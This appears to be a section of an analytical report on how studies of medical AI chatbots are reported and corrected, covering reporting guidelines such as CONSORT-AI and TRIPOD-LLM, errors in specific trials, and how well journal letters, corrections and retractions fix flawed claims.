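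No audit of CHART seems to have appeared yet, but some recent papers follow it closely. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which tested chatbots on vegetarian and vegan diets, reports the model identifiers and the dates and location of the queries. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* recorded its model identifiers, testing dates and prompting strategies during the study, which is more reliable than reconstructing them afterwards.

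### Whether journals can raise adherence

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) provide the best available evidence in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. They scored 65 trials of medical AI on all 51 items of CONSORT-AI, 37 of which it shares with the general CONSORT guideline for trials. Most of the trials tested older kinds of AI, such as image analysis.

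| Guideline the journal required | Trials | Median share of items reported |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 2 | 100% |
| CONSORT 2010, the general guideline | 30 | 92% |
| None | 35 | 82% |

The categories overlap. Two trials are too few to show the effect of requiring CONSORT-AI. The comparison for the general guideline includes more trials, but journals that require it may also have stricter editors and attract more experienced researchers. Martindale and colleagues suggest that greater editorial scrutiny may partly explain the difference.

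Only two of the 52 sampled journals required CONSORT-AI, and one more recommended it. In the 2026 audit, only nine of the 74 reports cited it. Those nine fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% in the other reports. After correction for multiple testing, the difference was significant for only two items, human–AI interaction and access to the tool or code. Careful authors are probably more likely both to cite a guideline and to report more, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between journals. An experiment that randomly assigned submitted papers to a compulsory checklist would show more clearly whether the checklist improves reporting.

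Reporting of the AI system's version has hardly improved, from 20% in the trials Martindale and colleagues reviewed to 23% in the later audit. The two teams used somewhat different scoring rules, but neither result suggests that the guideline has solved the problem.

### What disclosure did for the triage study

The Mount Sinai team cited TRIPOD-LLM when it disclosed that it had used a single prompt template. In the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the team described its approach as "one template, zero optimization iterations".

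The authors wrongly credit item 6b for this disclosure. Item 6b covers how developers built and trained a model, and it applies only to studies of new models or methods. Prompts and settings come under 6c, and the process of designing prompts comes under 9a. The mistake doesn't affect what the authors disclosed, but none of the reviewers mentioned it.

| What TRIPOD-LLM requires | What the authors disclosed | What remained unknown |
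|---|---|---|
| Model and date of use | ChatGPT Health, 9–11 January 2026 | Whether OpenAI changed it before the extra tests on 27 January |
| Prompts and how the team designed them | One template, no alternatives | Whether other wording would change the result |
| Agreement between assessors | Kappa of 0.90 between three physicians | Whether doctors outside the team would agree |
| Data and code | Prompts, replies and analysis code | Whether other emergencies would give a similar result |

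Others could check the paper's results because it disclosed its prompts and analysis code. One reviewer tried the code and reported that it worked. The Macquarie team could send the original prompt to other models and then remove its instructions to see what changed. Jia and colleagues could put all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence. If the paper had said only that the original team "asked ChatGPT Health to triage 60 cases", anyone could have blamed a different result on different wording.

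But disclosure did not make the 52% figure more robust. A team complies with the guideline whether it tests one prompt or 20, as long as it reports the number.

TRIPOD-LLM also does little to expose the study's other main weakness, the small number of emergencies. It explicitly requires studies to report the number of cases with each outcome or label only when they use patient data. For invented vignettes, the closest requirement is a general description of how the data are distributed. One reviewer worked out the number of emergencies from a figure.

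The same reviewer had to ask how well the physicians agreed on the reference answers, which TRIPOD-LLM does clearly require papers to report. An editor with a checklist could have caught that omission before peer review, leaving reviewers more time for problems that need medical or statistical judgment.

### CONSORT-AI and the Kenyan trial

The Kenyan trial should be close to a best case for CONSORT-AI. Agweyu and colleagues state that they followed the guideline, and two of its developers, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, co-wrote the paper.

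| CONSORT-AI item | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Version | AI Consult 2.0, running "GPT-4o (May 2025 release)" |
| Integration into the clinics | Built into the electronic record and switched on only for officers in the tool group |
| Input data | Everything the officer entered, except patient identifiers |
| Poor-quality input | No procedure in the methods section |
| Human–AI interaction | Officers wrote notes as usual, without a separate query, and could copy suggestions into the record |
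| Output and its role in decisions | Advice with a green, yellow or red signal, which officers could accept, change or disregard |
| Errors | A panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts |
| Access | Protocol already public, with the inputs, outputs and analysis code promised within 12 months |

The paper also goes beyond the guideline by reporting the temperature (0.1) and maximum reply length and describing the system prompt. Most of the 74 trial reports in the audit gave much less detail.

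Yet the May 2025 version can't be right as stated, because the trial enrolled its first patient on 22 April 2025. The year may be a mistake, since OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024. Or the clinics may have switched models during the trial, which the paper should have reported. Anyone who wants to repeat the trial with the same model would have to ask the authors which one was used. An assessor who checked only whether the paper gives a version would have missed the problem.

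There is a similar problem in the main analysis. The authors say that they followed the intention-to-treat principle, which means analysing all patients in the group to which the trial assigned them, whatever happened afterwards. According to the methods section, visits handled by an officer from the wrong group stayed in this analysis. According to the results section, the researchers removed 254 visits because of such problems, and the flow of patients confirms it:

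$$9{,}702 - 11 - 90 - 254 = 9{,}347$$

The 11 are patients who withdrew, and the 90 are patients the researchers lost touch with. The removed visits were split almost evenly between the groups (130 with the tool and 124 without). If treatment failed as often in these visits as in the rest of the trial, they would add only about five failures to the 196 in the analysis. The contradiction is therefore unlikely to change the main result much, but readers can calculate this only because the researchers reported the numbers at each step.

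They also disclosed a configuration error that a less thorough paper might have left out. It briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool and accounted for 45 protocol violations, or about 0.4% of visits.

### Complete reporting and sound design

Reporting guidelines take little effort to follow. Adding the prompt and date to an appendix takes minutes, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them two years later, when the model may have been retired. Without these details, a critic and an author can argue indefinitely about why their results differ.

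Journals rarely require the AI-specific guidelines, and 46 of the 74 trial reports named no reporting guideline at all. A paper can also cite a guideline and still leave out much of what it requires. Stricter journals could partly fix this, but a compulsory checklist would still not stop a team from testing only four emergencies and reporting the result as a percentage in the abstract.

Defenders reply that reporting guidelines were never meant to judge study design. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* notes that complete reporting is necessary for rigorous research but isn't sufficient. This fairly answers the complaint that TRIPOD-LLM didn't prevent the 52% headline. But "reported in accordance with TRIPOD-LLM" sounds to readers like a mark of quality, and it is better read as a claim that the paper contains the details needed to judge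 the study.

Other tools do assess risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct has distorted its result. RoB 2 is for randomised trials, PROBAST-AI is for prediction models, and QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. One section of RoB 2 covers deviations from the intended treatment, and *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that this section alone could lead to a high-risk rating. The Kenyan control officers' accidental access to the tool being tested would come under this section.

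An assessor using QUADAS-2 would ask the right questions about the Mount Sinai test, including how the researchers selected their cases and whether the reference standard is likely to be correct. The published materials are enough to answer both. The assessor would probably rate the selection of emergencies poorly, because the team wrote the cases itself and the headline result depends on two patients. Under TRIPOD-LLM, the study gets credit for describing those cases, however few there are.

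These assessments take far more work than checking which items a paper reports. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* didn't use PROBAST-AI on its 247 studies because the tool needs expert judgment, which the reviewers considered impractical for that many studies. Instead, they scored each study's transparency, giving points for details such as the model's name and the sample size. Excluding the less transparent studies changed the average results by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more transparent studies therefore reported about the same performance as the rest, but both groups' results could still be biased.

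The appraisal tools also need adapting for chatbot tests. The nephrology review used a modified QUADAS-2 for its 23 studies. QUADAS-2 normally checks whether researchers enrolled a fair sample of the patients who would get a test in practice. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* found only six original studies that assessed chatbots, and five of them used questions or invented cases instead of patients. For invented cases, someone first has to decide which real patients the cases are supposed to represent, and many papers leave this out.

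## Whether letters and corrections fix flawed claims

A reporting checklist can improve a paper only before publication. Anyone who finds a flaw later has to persuade the authors or the journal to act, and several of the steps a journal can take leave the article unchanged.

### Ways to challenge or change a published paper

| Form | What it is | Who decides | What happens to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
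| Letter and reply | A short criticism, often with the authors' answer | Editors | Stays the same, perhaps with a link to the letter |
| Matters Arising | A longer comment in the *Nature* journals (*Science* has Technical Comments) | Editors, after peer review | Stays the same, with a link |
| eLetter | An online comment on a *Science* article | Staff, who screen it but don't edit it | Stays the same |
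| Publisher correction | Repair of a mistake made in production | Publisher | Usually changes, with a notice |
| Author correction | Repair of a mistake by the authors | Editors, usually with the authors | Usually changes, with a notice |
| Expression of concern | A warning that the article may be unreliable, often during an investigation | Editors | Stays the same, with the warning attached |
| Retraction | Withdrawal of the article | Editors, sometimes at the authors' request | Stays online, marked as retracted |

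Names and rules vary between journals. The last column matters most to a doctor who finds a paper through a search engine. After a correction, the doctor reads the corrected text without doing anything extra, whereas a letter helps only readers who notice the link and follow it.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many medical journals follow, advises editors to retract an article when they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, so a good objection alone doesn't justify a retraction. If only a small part of the article is wrong, a correction is usually enough. Disagreeing with the article's conclusion is not a reason for either.

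Preprints are much easier to change. Authors can post a new version when they like, and the old versions normally stay online.

### How often critics get into print

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) looked up the policies of 330 leading journals in 22 fields for *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*. They found that 207 (63%) accepted some form of criticism after publication. All 15 clinical journals did, but they set the tightest limits, typically 400 words and four weeks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two weeks. These policies date from late 2019, so some may have changed.

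Limits like these work for objections based on the paper alone, but not for new experiments. Fraile Navarro and colleagues posted their first triage results 18 days after the ChatGPT Health paper came out, which would have met a four-week deadline. Their larger test on the original vignettes came more than seven months after the paper and would have missed that deadline. It contradicted their first finding, as free-text answers no longer did better.

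Hardwicke and colleagues took a random sample of 2,066 articles published in 2018 by journals that accepted critiques. Only 39 (1.9%) had a published critique linked to them, though the rate in clinical medicine was much higher, at 19 of 150 (13%). The 39 articles had 58 critiques between them, with a median length of 251 words, and 51 contained no new data or analysis. Lack of access to data may be one reason, since the original article stated that its data were available in only three of the 58 cases.

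The original authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their main claims were unchanged. Two critiques led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues didn't judge who was right, so the authors may have been stubborn, the critiques may have been weak, or both. Most of the critiques (45 of 58) questioned the interpretation of the results, which a correction notice isn't meant to settle, so the two corrections don't show how often journals leave errors in place.

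Because these rates are low, the absence of a letter doesn't mean an article is sound. If the 4,609 evaluations in the review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues attracted critiques at the overall rate, fewer than 100 would have one, compared with nearly 600 at the clinical rate. Both rates are probably too high for small specialist journals, whose articles get less attention.

Even a published critique may not reach the people who read the claim. Half of the 58 critiques were behind a paywall, including seven about articles that anyone could read for free. Hardwicke and colleagues did not measure whether the critiques changed how later papers cited the originals.

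### Letters about errors that anyone could check

If journals rarely correct papers because most criticism is a matter of opinion, letters that point out factual errors should lead to corrections more often. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested this with randomised trials, including drug trials. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, so that they can't later report only the favourable ones. The CONSORT guideline lets them change these outcomes if they disclose the change.

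The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them, the authors had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. For each of these 58 trials, the team sent the journal a standard letter that kept to its limits on time and length.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
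| *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 11 | 0 |
| NEJM | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **58** | **23 (40%)** |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Goldacre and colleagues report only one formal correction, by the BMJ. CONSORT listed all five journals as supporters, but NEJM told the team that it had never required authors to comply. NEJM's editors also said that any interested reader could compare a trial's report with its protocol and registration, a task that took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

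The editors had a reasonable argument for some of these decisions. Those at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance is important but "is not an altar at which to worship", and they found nothing in the articles they checked that would change the interpretation. The average trial had 12 secondary outcomes, and leaving one out may not affect how doctors treat patients. The argument is weaker for the 13 trials whose authors did not report a planned main outcome.

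Goldacre and colleagues made mistakes too, though they know of only two among the 756 discrepancies they identified. NEJM's editors made at least one in their rebuttal, confusing the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Since either side can be wrong, journals would do better to publish such letters with a reply, so that readers can check both.

### Letters that a chatbot may have written

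Editors now have a new reason to distrust letters. In 2025 Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd received a critical letter about their malaria paper in NEJM. The letter cited some of their earlier papers for claims those papers didn't make. According to McGill University, its writer was a physician who had published no letters before 2025 and published 84 that year, on 58 topics.

According to *Pandora's Box*, Chaccour and Rudd then looked for the same pattern in more than 730,000 letters from the past 20 years and found a small group of newcomers who had quickly become some of the world's most prolific letter writers. The newcomers' letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 in *The Lancet* and 122 in NEJM. The number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376%, according to *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*.

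This is good evidence that something changed after chatbots became popular, but it doesn't show which letters a chatbot wrote. Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, say only that the growth "seems attributable" to generative AI, while *Pandora's Box* says outright that the newcomers used chatbots. Whether the writer used a chatbot also doesn't determine whether a letter is correct or careful.

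Short deadlines for letters may make the problem worse. Someone with a chatbot can send a plausible letter within an hour of publication, but rerunning 960 prompts and checking the answers may take months. Editors who receive many near-identical critiques within days may also become less willing to read a serious one.

Journals sometimes retract letters as well as articles. Retraction Watch's *A student claimed to have a PhD in at least eight letters* (2026) describes a student who falsely claimed a doctorate in letters to several journals. Two JAMA journals retracted his letters at his request, but other journals had not corrected theirs by July. The problem was his credentials, so the case has no bearing on whether the studies he criticised were sound.

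### A letter and reply about ENT emergencies

A letter may change little even when the authors agree with it, as an exchange in the *Australian Journal of Otolaryngology* shows. For *Paging Dr. ChatGPT*, published in February 2025, Soon and Perry asked the free version of ChatGPT 17 questions about ten ear, nose and throat (ENT) emergencies, such as a child with a fever and a red, painful swelling behind the ear. They asked each question three times over three days in June 2024. Three consultants rated the answers for accuracy and safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

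The average ratings were 3.8 for accuracy and 4.3 for safety, and the abstract concluded that the answers were "reasonably safe and accurate". It also warned that many Australians would struggle to understand them, because the answers required about 14 years of education, seven more than the government recommends for public information.

Austen Lennon of Cardiff University's medical school sent the journal a letter in April. The editors invited a reply from Soon and Perry, accepted both pieces on the same day in June and published them in August, six months after the article. Neither piece went to outside reviewers.

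| Concern raised by Lennon (2025), in *Discussing the concerns raised by the use of ChatGPT in ENT emergencies* | Response by Soon and Perry (2025), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor* |
|---|---|
| Patients can't tell a common problem, for which the answers were better, from an unusual one | Agreed that patients often lack the expertise, and added that the answers are hard to read |
| ChatGPT may give different answers to the same question | Agreed that this limits its use for educating patients |
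| Nobody knows who is responsible if a patient comes to harm | Called liability a grey area and noted that OpenAI's disclaimers leave the risk with the user |
| Reliance on AI could widen health inequalities | Agreed that this needs attention before wide use |

Soon and Perry conceded something on every point, but Lennon hadn't said that any number or statement in the article was wrong, so they had nothing to correct. They defended their study's purpose by arguing that patients use ChatGPT whether or not doctors approve. An estimated 9.9% of Australian adults had asked it about health, so it is worth knowing whether its answers are safe. In June 2026 the article's abstract still had the same conclusion, with no notice above it.

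Lennon's concerns were reasonable, but most of them would apply to any study of a health chatbot. Neither side mentioned a more specific problem with the article. Soon and Perry write in the discussion that the safety ratings ranged from 4 to 5. But the answers about the child with the swollen ear, who probably has a bone infection called acute mastoiditis, had an average safety rating of 3.6 (standard deviation 1.3), which is impossible if no rating was below 4.

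Soon and Perry may have meant the median for each scenario, but individual ratings must have been lower still. If every rating for this case had been between 3 and 5, the standard deviation could have been at most

$$\sqrt{(5-3.6)(3.6-3)} \approx 0.92$$

or about 1.1 with the usual correction for a sample as small as three. The reported 1.3 is higher than that, so at least one consultant must have given an answer a 1 or a 2, which is on the unsafe side of the scale.

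One low rating doesn't prove that the advice was dangerous, since the consultants could have disagreed. But "reasonably safe" describes the answers on average, and a parent whose child has mastoiditis gets a single answer. A letter about this could have led to a correction of the stated range and perhaps to publication of the lowest ratings. Lennon's letter gave readers useful warnings but did not address the safety claim.

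### What happened after the disputed papers

The Oxford trial with members of the public has a formal correction for a graph labelling error that doesn't affect its findings. According to Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Publisher Correction* (2026), the third label on the vertical axes of two graphs was 80 instead of 40. The publisher fixed the web page and the PDF. Anyone who comes across the notice in search results could easily assume it corrected a more serious error.

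The main public criticism of the ChatGPT Health paper is a preprint by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who have corrected it more thoroughly than journals usually correct articles. In the October version, they state that the general claim they made in March "is not supported". However, nobody alerts people who read or cited the March version.

*Nature Medicine*, by contrast, could change the abstract of the ChatGPT Health paper only by issuing a notice. It is unclear whether the journal has published a reply or a notice. Anyone citing the 52% should check the article's page first, but the lack of a notice would not mean that the criticism had been refuted.

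OpenEvidence went much further and called for the retraction of the NYU comparison of general chatbots and clinical tools. Most of its objections don't meet the usual standard for retraction. If the general models had seen MedQA questions in training, the study would still have reported their scores correctly, and the dispute would be about what those scores mean. The company's accusation of a hidden conflict of interest is more serious for the journal. Editors can ask for documents and correct a disclosure, and the ethics committee's guidelines allow retraction if an undisclosed interest would have unduly affected how people interpreted the work. It is also unclear how *Nature Medicine* handled the demand, or whether OpenEvidence ever submitted it through the journal's formal process.

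In the eLetter about the *Science* paper, allenlimd didn't ask for a correction, writing that the objections "do not invalidate the paper" and that Brodeur and colleagues were more cautious than the news coverage. The online format allowed a detailed argument, far longer than the 300 words *Science* allowed for an ordinary letter in 2019. But the eLetter also misdescribed how the emergency diagnoses were scored, a mistake a peer reviewer might have caught. In a commentary printed alongside the article, Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse had already warned that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". Neither the eLetter nor the commentary changed the 89% figure in the article or the headlines.

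### Which flaws a correction could fix

| Problem | Type | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial: wrong labels on a graph | Production error | Publisher correction, already made |
| Kenyan trial: names a model release dated after the trial began | Factual error | Author correction |
| "None of the other answers" test: text gives the drop in correct answers as the number of wrong ones | Factual error | Author correction |
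| NYU comparison: alleged undisclosed interest | Disputed fact | Inquiry by the editors, and a correction if they confirm it |
| ChatGPT Health: 52% comes from two invented patients | Emphasis | Critique and reply |
| *Science* paper: 89% comes from a checklist without penalties | Interpretation | Critique and reply |

The factual errors are the easiest to correct, but they hardly affect what a doctor would conclude from these papers. The last two problems matter much more, but neither is formally an error. The Mount Sinai team calculated its percentage correctly, so the journal has no number to correct.

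Journals have good reasons for keeping this distinction. An editor who rewrote an abstract each time a critic objected would replace the authors' judgement with the editor's, and the critic might be wrong. For example, an editor who had accepted the first Macquarie result in March might have added a statement that ordinary conversation improves triage, and then had to remove it in October.

Datasets are easier to correct than articles, but correcting a dataset may not correct the papers that used it. When new versions of MedCalc-Bench came out, for example, papers that had reported scores on the original labels stayed the same.

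Retractions are a poor measure of how many evaluations of medical language models are unreliable. No reliable count of these retractions seems to exist, and a useful one would have to separate retractions for false results from those for problems such as plagiarism or a false credential. Retraction would also be the wrong remedy for an honest, accurately reported study whose conclusion about safety doesn't follow from its results.

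Authors can address misleading emphasis even while a dispute with a critic is unresolved. The Mount Sinai team could ask *Nature Medicine* to add to the abstract that the 52% refers to 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes. The supplement already gives those counts, so the team would not have to concede anything about the design. A doctor who read only the abstract would then at least know how few cases the percentage is based on.
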